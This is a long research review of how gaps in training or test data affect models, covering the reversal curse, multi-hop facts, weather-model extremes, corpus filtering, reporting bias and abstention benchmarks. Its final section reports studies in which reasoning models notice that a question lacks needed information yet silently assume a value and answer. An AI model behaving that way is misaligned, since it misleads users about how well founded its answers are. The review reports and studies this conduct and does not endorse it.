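A model may learn two facts without ever seeing them connected. In the simplest case, it sees a single fact stated in only one direction. For *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then could not say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Because the facts were invented, the researchers could be sure that the models had never seen them the other way round. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

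Models can usually reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues gave models the same new information either in the prompt or through further training. The models generally drew more flexible conclusions, including reversals, from the prompt. The researchers then had a model write out inferences that were implicit in the training text and added these to the training data, which reduced the difference.

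In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can combine two facts they have learned. The researchers wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work, plus one friend and one enemy. For example, a model might learn that Ana's friend is Boris and that Boris was born on 3 May. The researchers then test whether it can answer when Ana's friend was born.

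The researchers split the people into two groups. The pretraining data contained individual biographies for both groups, but it could include sentences combining two facts only for the first. No friendships crossed between the groups, so nobody in the second group could appear in a combined sentence by accident. After pretraining, the researchers trained the models to answer questions about three quarters of the first group, then tested them on the remaining quarter and on the second group.

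Models pretrained without any combined sentences recalled 97% of the individual facts about people in the second group but correctly answered only about 1% of the two-step questions about them. Accuracy was equally low for models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters. The next table shows the accuracy on two-step questions when the researchers added different kinds of combined sentences for the first group.

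| Sentences added for the first group | First group (new questions) | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Friend named ("Ana's friend Boris was born on 3 May") | 2% | 2% |
| Friend not named ("Ana's friend was born on 3 May") | 54% | 1% |
| Friend not named, in a structured notation | 71% | 1% |
| Both versions, in ordinary language and notation | 76% | 1% |

No combination of formats helped the second group. The first group's higher scores may reflect little combining of facts, because the added sentences could contain the answer itself. Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Scores on questions that needed three steps stayed at 1% or 2%, even for the first group.

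These were small models trained on artificial text, and they had to answer at once, without writing out intermediate steps. That last condition matters a lot in practice, because a model that can first write "Ana's friend is Boris" has turned one two-step question into two simple ones. Karmim and colleagues list such step-by-step reasoning among the existing solutions. They also point out that real documents often mention related facts together, which might provide some of the missing links, but their artificial data can't show whether it does. The result is most relevant when a model doesn't know that two facts belong together, because it then won't write out the steps between them.

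Models can usually combine facts more easily when the facts are in the prompt, but they still need the skill to do it. Allen-Zhu tested this on models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on at least a trillion tokens of good-quality web text and given no further training. Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years, told them which of the three shared a birth year with each of three other people, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The largest standard models were right about 50% of the time when the prompt contained nothing else, but adding about 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

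Allen-Zhu didn't delete anything, so the experiment can't prove that a lack of suitable examples caused the failure. He does think examples are the remedy, and suggests including simple reasoning problems early in pretraining because a skill that is missing at the end of pretraining can be hard to add later. Commercial models go through much more training after pretraining and handle much harder problems.

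### Missing background

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, asked whether a model learns less from a document when it lacks the background knowledge that the document assumes. They collected 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the OLMo-2 models' training data ended, and checked that the data did not contain them. They then continued the models' pretraining with these documents mixed in.

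The models lacked some of the background. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 69% on questions about the concepts that the documents assumed, and training on specially written textbook chapters raised this to 73%. The same training raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 44% to 55%. The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the documents with and without background material. It learned more from the documents when textbook chapters were added than when it trained on only the documents and paraphrases of them, mostly on questions that required an inference. Adding the works that the documents cite helped more with questions about stated facts, possibly because the cited works often contained the same phrases.

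These comparisons gave the model extra text, so it might have learned more because it had more to learn from. When Lee and colleagues held the amount of text constant, background material was no longer consistently better than additional paraphrases. Its effects also varied between computer science, law and medicine. So the evidence that missing background holds back learning is fairly weak, at least for models that already know most of it. Missing background might matter more for a model that knows almost nothing about a field, such as the models trained on filtered data in the biology experiment.

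New documents may also lack the tutorials, blog posts and forum answers that build up around famous older ones. Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite each document as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers. They then briefly continued the 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining on either the rewritten versions or repeated copies of the originals, using the same amount of text for each. Accuracy on inference questions was 41% before this training, 42% after training on the originals, and 51% after training on the rewritten versions alone. For questions about stated facts, the figures were 34%, 37% and 42%.

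The improvement on stated facts is surprising because the exact phrases the questions asked for appeared less often in the rewritten versions. Both versions contained the relevant facts, but the model learned them better when they came with explanations. The advantage was larger in bigger models and nearly absent at 1 billion parameters. The rewriting model did not need much knowledge of its own, since it only had to restate the text it was given.

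### Missing kinds of event

The gaps discussed so far are in text. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed a kind of event from a weather model's training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but stronger or rarer than anything on record. The usual hope is that a model can learn the physics from weaker storms and apply it to stronger ones.

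They used FourCastNet, an AI model that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts it six hours later, then repeats the process with its own prediction. It learns from a global record of past weather. The researchers trained it on the years 1979 to 2015 in five versions:

- with the full record
- without the days when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means without cyclones of Category 3 to 5
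- with the same amount of data removed at random, but all the strong cyclones kept
- without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only
- without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only

A cyclone is stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. Taking the strong cyclones out everywhere removed 25% of the data, so the researchers also needed the version with random deletions. They trained each of the five versions five times from different random starting points, and tested all 25 models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

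The models trained on the full record and those trained with random deletions forecast the cyclones' growth fairly well, although they tended to underestimate it. The models trained without any strong tropical cyclones failed. When a forecast began with a weak cyclone, they predicted that it would strengthen for about a day and then nearly stop strengthening, close to the 988-hectopascal limit of their training data. When the cyclone was already beyond that limit at the start, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was unreliable.

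These models predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the models trained on the full record, so a forecaster who checked only average accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

Strong cyclones from other oceans partly made up for the missing ones. Models trained without strong western Pacific cyclones, but with strong ones from the Atlantic and elsewhere, did much better on Pacific cyclones than models trained without any strong cyclones. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific cyclones in the test, they did about as well as models trained on the full record. The result held at least partly in reverse, for models trained without strong Atlantic cyclones. The models could instead have learned that strong cyclones happen only in certain places, because their inputs show where on the globe a storm is.

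Storms from outside the tropics did not make up for the strong tropical cyclones missing from the training data, even though the models had seen plenty of higher-latitude storms with equally low pressure. Those storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get it from warm, moist air rising and releasing heat. Wind and pressure are also related differently in the two. The training data needed to include extremes produced by a similar process, not just the same extreme values.

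Sun and colleagues tested whether the failing models had learned less physics than the successful ones by checking the forecasts against a balance of forces that real cyclones obey. Near the centre of the storm, all the models' forecasts violated this balance, and the successful models were no more consistent with it than the failing ones. The successful models seem to have done well because they were trained on similar storms, not because they had learned this law.

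The experiment used only one weather model and one type of event. The gap was also large, since the models had to extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5, while a real record-breaking storm will often be only a little stronger than previous ones. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way, but have not tested this. They suggest simulating the missing storms with conventional physics-based models and adding the results to the training data.

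*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. It finds that AI models used in daily forecasting improve cyclone forecasts in several respects. Their relative advantage over a leading conventional forecasting system was larger near cyclones than across the whole globe. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the study did not remove strong storms from the training data, and a model can be very good at forecasting the kinds of cyclone it has seen and still fail on one that is far stronger.

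### Facts that only hints reveal

The strongest evidence against this comes from experiments in which models worked out a fact that no training document stated. Treutlein and colleagues reported several in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one, they trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and known cities. The city was Paris, but nothing in the additional training data said so. Afterwards, the models could often identify the city as Paris, and could answer questions about it, such as what people commonly eat there. They did this without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

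The hints in this experiment contained enough information to identify the city. The distance to one known city places City 50337 on a circle around that known city. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third shows which is correct. A good enough reasoner could therefore recover the deleted statement "City 50337 is Paris". A deleted birthday could not be recovered this way, because nothing else in the data depends on it.

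Other tests in the same work had models identify a mathematical function from examples of its inputs and outputs, or tell which way a coin was biased from individual tosses. The models did this unreliably, especially when they were smaller or the patterns were more complicated, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. In a later paper, *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to choose risky options in decisions about money, using examples that never described the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. So the effect is not limited to puzzles about cities, but the models in both studies had already learned the relevant concepts, such as Paris and risk, in pretraining and only had to connect new information to them.

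### What separates the gaps that models bridged

GPT-4 could identify a city from scattered distances, yet models of the same period could not reverse a simple sentence. A plausible explanation is that models bridge a gap when doing so helps them predict the data they still have. A model that treats City 50337 as Paris can predict every distance in its training data. Likewise, what a weather model learns about strong cyclones in the Atlantic helps it predict the Atlantic data, and much of it also applies to the Pacific. In the invented biographies, however, connecting Ana to Boris's birthday makes no sentence easier to predict, so training did not push the models to learn the connection. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

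On this account, models failed to fill two kinds of gaps. When individual facts or Category 5 cyclones were removed, the remaining data held too little information about them, and a model can recover them only from new information, such as a passage in the prompt or simulated storms. Reversed and combined facts were fully implied by the data, and models could often recover them by reasoning step by step or by training on written-out inferences.

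A model might be able to piece together a missing subject from the text that remains, since text on neighbouring subjects may contain many hints about it. In the biology experiment, models with 6.9 billion parameters did not do this. Larger models may be better at it, if the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is any guide, so a filter that keeps a small model from learning a subject might not work as well on a large one.

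## Studies that compare training corpora of different quality

The biology filter removed at most about 9% of the documents, but filters meant to improve quality often remove far more. The classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages, discarded more than 90% of the text, keeping 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) report in *The FineWeb Datasets* that models trained on the remainder did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the full collection. This result needs explaining if missing data harm learning.

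### How the comparisons work

As in the deletion experiments, researchers give the same tests to models that differ only in their training data. Penedo and colleagues mostly trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens each. For each version of the data, they trained two models with different random samples and starting weights, then averaged the scores. In total they trained more than 70 models, using an estimated 80,000 hours of processor time.

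Every model in such a comparison trains on the same number of tokens, and 28 billion is a small part of either collection. The comparison is therefore between two mixtures of text, and doesn't test what happens when a model uses up a smaller collection and has to repeat it.

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a contest for comparing training corpora, with a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens, fixed training recipes and 53 tests. They also ran 416 experiments of their own. At 7 billion parameters, changing only the details of the filter moved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 35% to 44%. Human judgements of quality were little help in finding good training text. The best collection kept 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool. Results from small models predicted those from larger ones fairly well. Across ten ways of preparing the data,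 scores at 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion, though today's commercial models are much larger than either.

The main weakness of the design is that it measures quality only by scores on the chosen tests. Penedo and colleagues chose tests on which small models beat guessing, improved steadily during training and scored about the same from run to run. These criteria are sensible, but they exclude anything a small model can't do. The choice of tests can also change whether a filtering rule appears to help. C4, an older collection, was built with a rule that deletes every page containing a curly bracket. When Penedo and colleagues applied the rule, it removed 2.8% of the tokens and slightly improved scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Many programming languages use curly brackets, so the rule also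 deletes a good deal of code and might have lowered scores on a programming test.

### Old data and missing sources

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. To study the effect of the data's age, they rebuilt C4 as it would have been in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a model on each version. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks from particular years and tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from various years.

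Models did worse the further apart in time their pretraining data and the test were, and fine-tuning on data from the test's year didn't make up for the gap. A year's mismatch in pretraining lowered performance about a seventh as much as a year's mismatch in fine-tuning. Performance fell more steeply when the test was newer than the data, but the model pretrained on 2022 data also did worse than earlier models on tests from the Obama years. A newer collection of web text can have gaps about the past because it doesn't keep everything that was in older collections.

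Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from the Pile, a collection of 22 sources. The next table shows the percentage change in scores on several groups of questions, compared with a model trained on the whole collection.

| Source removed | Share of the data | All questions | Biomedical questions | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 27% | −4.8 | −4.6 | −5.9 |
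| Books | 7% | −2.7 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| PubMed | 15% | −1.2 | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| Academic texts | 13% | +0.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | −1.2 | +1.2 |

Removing books did more damage than removing almost three times as much code and mathematics, so the amount of missing text doesn't explain these results. Removing PubMed hurt biomedical answers most, as one would expect if the model lacked the relevant information. But removing academic texts didn't hurt answers to academic questions, while removing general web pages did. Longpre and colleagues suspect that web pages and books also cover many academic topics, and that the questions required little beyond what such sources contain. Removing a source can therefore leave in place most of the information needed to answer the test questions.

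Each row depends on a single model, so differences of a few per cent could be due to chance. Removing Wikipedia, which made up only 2% of the data, appeared to raise the score on one group of questions by 7%.

### What a quality filter selects

Many filters are classifiers that score each page. According to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), developers of "educational" filters have a language model rate sample pages, typically from 0 to 5, and train a smaller program to predict those ratings. Other developers train a classifier to distinguish a small trusted collection from ordinary web text, then keep the web pages it scores as most similar to the collection.

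Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied this second method and found that it doesn't work as developers commonly believe. If the classifier is as good as possible, its score for a page *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *p*trusted(*x*) / (*p*trusted(*x*) + *p*web(*x*))

where the two probabilities are how likely the page is in each collection. Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 2% of the trusted collection and 1% of the web, while worked science exercises make up 1% of the trusted collection and 0.1% of the web. The articles are more typical of the trusted collection, but they score 0.67 and the exercises score 0.91. A page gets a high score partly by being unlike the rest of the web.

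The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web collection. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. With most of the trusted collections, the models got better at predicting the trusted text at first and then got worse. With two of them, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted text less well than a model trained on unfiltered web pages. If the filter were selecting text that resembled the trusted collection, stricter filtering should have improved these predictions.

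Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted collection into tenths by its own classifier scores. As the filter became stricter, the models predicted the top tenth better but the bottom tenth much worse. The filter had in effect dropped part of the collection that was supposed to define quality. The researchers consider this beneficial because the low-scoring part was further from the test questions. The filter that raised ARC-Easy scores most used ARC-Easy itself as the trusted collection, so quality in these experiments largely meant closeness to the test.

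Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a stricter criterion for whether one set of text is cleaner than another. A model trained on the clean set should predict even the dirty set better than a model trained on the dirty set does, because clean text is easier to learn from. Deliberate mixtures of clean and dirty documents met this criterion, but the fractions selected by the classifiers did not. They conclude that the classifier scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject.

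### Gaps that cleaning creates

A quality filter can remove a subject unintentionally. Longpre and colleagues scored the Pile's sources with a classifier that Google had used for its language models, and found low scores for biomedical papers, academic papers and code. They warn that filters trained on a narrow idea of good writing may discard useful specialised text.

The losses from filtering are hard to predict from the classifier's quality scores, however. When Longpre and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 9% of C4, average performance on their questions rose by 2.5%, with the largest gains, about 6% each, on academic and biomedical questions. Performance on questions about books fell by 2.2%, although the classifier rated books highly. The strictest setting removed 54% of the text and left average performance slightly above that of the unfiltered model, but the loss on books grew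 to 6.7%.

Filters for toxic language (insults, threats, profanity) also remove some well-written text, because books contained more profane and sexual material than the other sources. When Longpre and colleagues removed the most toxic 39% of C4, average scores on questions unrelated to toxicity fell by 2.7%, and the models became worse at recognising toxic language. Some of the fall may be due to the smaller amount of data, although removing the *least* toxic 8% raised the average by 1.7%.

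These measurements cover subjects and kinds of text, but writing in some dialects is probably lost in a similar way, because a classifier trained on Wikipedia and books has few examples of good writing in dialects that seldom appear there. The toxicity classifier that Longpre and colleagues used also mislabels some neutral text, and it learned from annotators whose ideas of offensive language may differ from the writers'. Developers might not notice such losses by reading samples. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), the researchers' checks included reading the 25 highest-ranked and 25 lowest-ranked samples. This would expose a classifier that ranks gibberish highly, but 50 samples can't show which communities' writing has become scarce.

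Deleting duplicates can remove better text than it keeps. Penedo and colleagues first deleted duplicates across all 96 of their web snapshots, starting from the newest, so an older snapshot kept only text that did not appear in a later one. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and barely improved the models. For one snapshot from 2013, the researchers trained one model on the 10% that survived and another on the deleted text, after removing the duplicates within that text. The deleted text produced the better model. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

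A likely explanation is that good pages stay online for years and bad ones disappear. Removing duplicates across snapshots left the good pages in the newer ones, but a page that had appeared in 50 snapshots now counted no more than a spam page that had appeared in one. The experiments on rare facts showed that repetition also helps models learn. Penedo and colleagues got better results by removing duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion. They think most of the benefit of removing duplicates comes from deleting pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that deleting the extra copies of less common pages may do harm.

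### Adding text that developers usually remove

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether adding toxic text to the training data would make the finished model easier to control. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and varied 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25%.

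They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. The table compares a model trained only on C4 with one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction error on ordinary web text means steering has damaged the model more.

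| Steering | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, C4 only | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and the steering did much less damage. Strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model than to the clean one, so its advantage is clearest with weak steering. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers also worked better on the 4chan model, reducing its toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. The benefits shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

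Li and colleagues suggest that a model with few examples of a concept represents it in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so suppressing that concept also disrupts the others. In a toy model with more patterns to represent than it had dimensions, a rare pattern became more distinct from the others as its share of the data grew. If the same is true of toxicity, filtering out toxic text makes the model's representation of toxicity less distinct and the behaviour harder to correct. The language models also scored better on MMLU with a moderate amount of 4chan text, but they had trained on more text in total, so this is weak evidence that they learned anything general from 4chan.

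### Reporting bias

Some information is missing from text even before it is filtered, because people tend not to write down what they expect readers to know already. Linguists call this reporting bias. For example, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", because a yellow banana's colour is rarely worth mentioning. For the same reason, "people murder" is more common than "people breathe".

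Reporting bias makes data missing not at random, as in the laboratory notebook that recorded few failures. Suppose 95% of the bananas people write about are yellow and the rest are green, and writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and half of the green ones. Only about 28% of the bananas with a stated colour will be yellow. Collecting ten times as much text from writers with the same habits would not change that percentage.

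Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested whether more data makes up for what captions leave out when models learn from captioned images. They looked at position, number, negation and time. Colour gives such models less trouble, because they can learn what yellow looks like from other objects. Someone photographing two pets will write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat left of a dog" or "there are no parrots". In LAION, a collection of up to two billion captioned images, the researchers estimated that 0.1% of captions actually described a position and 0.1% a negation, while the word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%.

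One study tested 32 versions of one type of model, which differed in size, number of training images and length of training. Scaling up did not improve reasoning about position or time. It improved negation very slightly and counting somewhat more, though matching people at counting would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages made the one model tested this way worse overall, probably because speakers of those languages leave out the same things. The models scored about 12% on negation, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the word "not" had little effect on their answers.

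Annotators included more of the missing information when the instructions asked for it. The researchers had people caption the same 100 images under different instructions. Under an existing dataset's instructions, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% referred to time. When the instructions asked for both, the figures were 52% and 44%. Longer captions alone didn't help, because people wrote more about what they already tended to mention. The researchers lacked the resources to pretrain a model on such captions, but they fine-tuned one on 26,000 examples in which counting was about as common as in the new captions. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples.

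This is good evidence that more of the same captions won't fill the gap efficiently, but the gap isn't permanent. Several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on position, and OpenAI's o1 reached 65% on negation. Their developers haven't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from specially collected captions. The experiment also doesn't show what happens in models that learn only from text, since their training data may include children's books that state outright what most writers leave out.

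### Missing values and wrong values

Corpus comparisons usually change several properties of the text at once. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) changed one property at a time in nine tables of data on subjects such as bank loans and house prices. They tested 15 conventional algorithms, not language models. They blanked out values, replaced values with wrong ones, gave rows the wrong answers, added duplicates, wrote the same category in several ways, or made some categories much rarer than others. They did this to the training data, the test data, or both.

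Duplicates and inconsistent names mostly did little harm, and rare categories mattered mainly in extreme cases. Missing and wrong values both did serious damage. For algorithms that sort cases into categories, the result depended on where the gaps were:

- With gaps only in the training data, performance fell surprisingly little as long as less than 40% of the values were missing.
- With gaps only in the test data, performance fell faster, and eventually below that of a rule that always picks the most common category.
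- With gaps in both, the damage was smaller than with gaps only in the test data.

Wrong values in the test data did less harm than missing ones. As the share of wrong values grew, performance declined steadily but mostly stayed above that of the simple rule. When up to 20% of the answers in the training data were wrong, most algorithms lost no more than 10% of their score.

Many of the algorithms can't process a blank, so the researchers replaced each missing value with a placeholder outside the normal range, such as −1 for a person's age. An algorithm that has never seen a placeholder treats −1 as an age, which makes the missing value in effect a very wrong one, whereas the deliberately wrong numbers were often close to the true ones. The results therefore don't show that a missing value is worse than a wrong one. An algorithm trained on data with gaps can learn that −1 carries no information,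 which probably explains why gaps in both sets did less damage. The experiment is better evidence about the harm of failing to recognise a gap than about the harm of the gap itself.

Budach and colleagues also removed values only completely at random, so their results may understate the harm from other missingness mechanisms.

### How much of quality is completeness

*A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) quotes a common definition of good data as data that are fit for use, and lists completeness as one aspect alongside others such as accuracy, consistency and timeliness. Some of the gains in the corpus studies clearly came from improving these other aspects. In *DataComp-LM*, extracting text from web pages with better software, instead of using the web archive's ready-made text, raised average scores by at least 2.5 points. Penedo and colleagues found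 that the ready-made text contained too much boilerplate, such as menus, so this gain came mostly from removing noise.

FineWeb-Edu succeeded partly because it gives models more complete coverage of the subjects on the tests, even though its filter discarded 90% of the original text. Suppose 5% of ordinary web text helps with the subjects of a test, and 30% of the filtered text does. A model trained on 28 billion tokens would read 1.4 billion useful tokens from the ordinary collection, or 8.4 billion from the filtered one. But the model trained on filtered text may have read almost nothing about a subject that the filter removed, and its test scores won't show this unless the test includes that subject.

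So when a study finds that one corpus has higher quality than another, the better corpus usually has less noise, better coverage of the tested subjects, or both, and researchers can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. The finding is poor evidence that the better corpus has fewer gaps overall. Developers could look for gaps by measuring how well a model predicts the pages that the filter removed, much as Nait Saada and colleagues did with the lowest-scoring tenth of their trusted collection.

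## Tests that leave out information needed for the answer

A question may leave out information needed for the answer, even if the model's training data are complete. The algorithms that Budach and colleagues tested did worst when values were missing only from the test cases, and they had no way to report that a value was missing. A language model can report this or ask for the value. Researchers test whether it does by removing a necessary premise from a solvable problem and giving the model the rest.

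### Removing a premise

Suppose Jenny has a pizza with 12 slices. She gives a third of it to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices herself. How many are left? Bill gets 4 and Mark gets 3, so 3 are left. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this problem that leaves out the number of slices. The question then has no unique answer, because 8 slices would be left if the pizza had 24.

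*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to such questions into five kinds and scores each from 0 to 100. The examples here apply this scheme to the pizza.

| Kind of response | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Silent invention | "There are 3 slices left." | 0 |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming the pizza had 12 slices, 3 are left." | 25 |
| Abstention | "The number of slices is missing, so I can't answer." | 50 |
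| Conditional formula | "If the pizza had *n* slices, 5*n*/12 − 2 are left." | 75 |
| Question back | "How many slices did the pizza have?" | 100 |

The ranking is debatable because a model scores less for assuming 12 slices than for giving up. If nobody cuts a slice, the number of slices must be a multiple of 12, and very few pizzas have 24, so 12 is a sensible inference to the best explanation. Other questions offer no such clue. In one from Tong and colleagues, Olivia answers all ten problems in a contest and scores 29, but the question no longer states how many points a right answer gains or a wrong one loses. She got 7 right if a right answer gains 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, but 9 right if the values are 4 and 7.

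Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Gu and colleagues instructed the model that graded answers during training to treat a formula with variables as a failure to abstain, whereas Tong and colleagues prefer a formula to an abstention. Scores from the two studies therefore aren't comparable.

To produce these questions in bulk, Tong and colleagues have a language model split a problem into its conditions and identify which ones each step of the solution uses. The software then picks a condition that the answer depends on, removes it or makes it vaguer, and rewrites the problem so that it reads naturally. For example, it may delete a number, or say that a girl sat *with* two others instead of *between* them. A check then discards problems that still have an answer. On 556 candidates that people also reviewed, this check agreed with them 93% of the time. The researchers made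 120,000 training questions this way, along with a separate test of 274 questions that people verified.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used a cruder method for the mathematics and science questions in *AbstentionBench*. They deleted everything before the final question, which would reduce the pizza problem to "How many slices are left?" The full benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets, and also covers false premises, outdated information and questions whose answers nobody knows.

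These artificial gaps are probably tidier than the ones people leave by accident. Some of the questions also push the model towards guessing. One of Tong and colleagues' altered problems, for example, states that the answer should be a number. Many of the original problems have been public for years, and Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* that models may have seen some of them in training. A model that remembers the problem about Jenny's pizza could fill in the missing 12 from memory, and the test would count it as made up.

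### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Gu and colleagues report that current leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information, although they answered most complete questions correctly. The lowest figure matches that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model, so that figure isn't evidence about the strongest systems.

A model could fail to abstain because it didn't detect that information was missing, or because it detected this and answered anyway. To separate the two, Gu and colleagues had a language model read each response, including the reasoning, and judge whether the tested model had detected that something was missing. Before any extra training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, detected missing information in 53% of cases and abstained in 21%. So it still answered in about 60% of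 the cases where it had detected the problem. They call this the detection-to-abstention gap.

They then tried three remedies. The first was a prompt telling the model to first check whether it had all the necessary information. The second was plain reinforcement learning on a mix of complete and incomplete problems, with a reward for abstaining on the incomplete ones. The third was their own judge-first training. All figures in the table are percentages.

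| | Qwen: noticed | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: complete questions correct | DeepSeek: noticed | DeepSeek: abstained | DeepSeek: complete questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| Prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 |
| Judge-first training | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |

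One of these figures is uncertain. For Qwen after plain reinforcement learning, Gu and colleagues report a detection rate of 69.4% in their tables but 77.8% in their text. The model answered anyway in 18% of the cases it noticed if the rate is 77.8%, but in only 8% if it is 69.4%. The figures for DeepSeek are consistent, and that model answered anyway in about 19% of the cases it noticed.

Part of this remaining difference may be a reasonable response to the reward. Under plain reinforcement learning, a model earned 1 point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for abstaining on a complete question. Suppose a model assigns probability *u* to a premise being missing and always solves complete problems correctly. Abstaining earns *u* − (1 − *u*) = 2*u* − 1 points on average, and answering earns 1 − *u*, so abstaining is better only if *u*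 is more than two thirds. A model that estimates a 60% chance of a missing premise could therefore mention it, which may count as noticing, and still earn more on average by answering.

Untrained models had no such reward, so there must be other reasons. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models identify the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning and then keep going. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical sequence in which a model writes something like "we need to know", soon adds "let us assume", and then calculates at length from the assumption.

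Models may be more likely to answer a question with missing information when it resembles a familiar kind of problem. Gu and colleagues examined a question about the probability that three points are all close together, which left out how the points were chosen. The original model assumed the usual set-up from mathematics contests and went ahead with the problem, with little uncertainty about each next word. The researchers think it had probably seen many similar problems. The judge-first model was most uncertain at the words that named the missing details, and it declined to answer.

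Judge-first training makes the model begin by briefly checking what the question provides and what it asks for, then judge the question "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and explain what is missing. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on 1,091 examples of this format. They then used reinforcement learning that also rewarded the model for following its own verdict, and slightly favoured shorter responses when the model wrongly answered an incomplete question.

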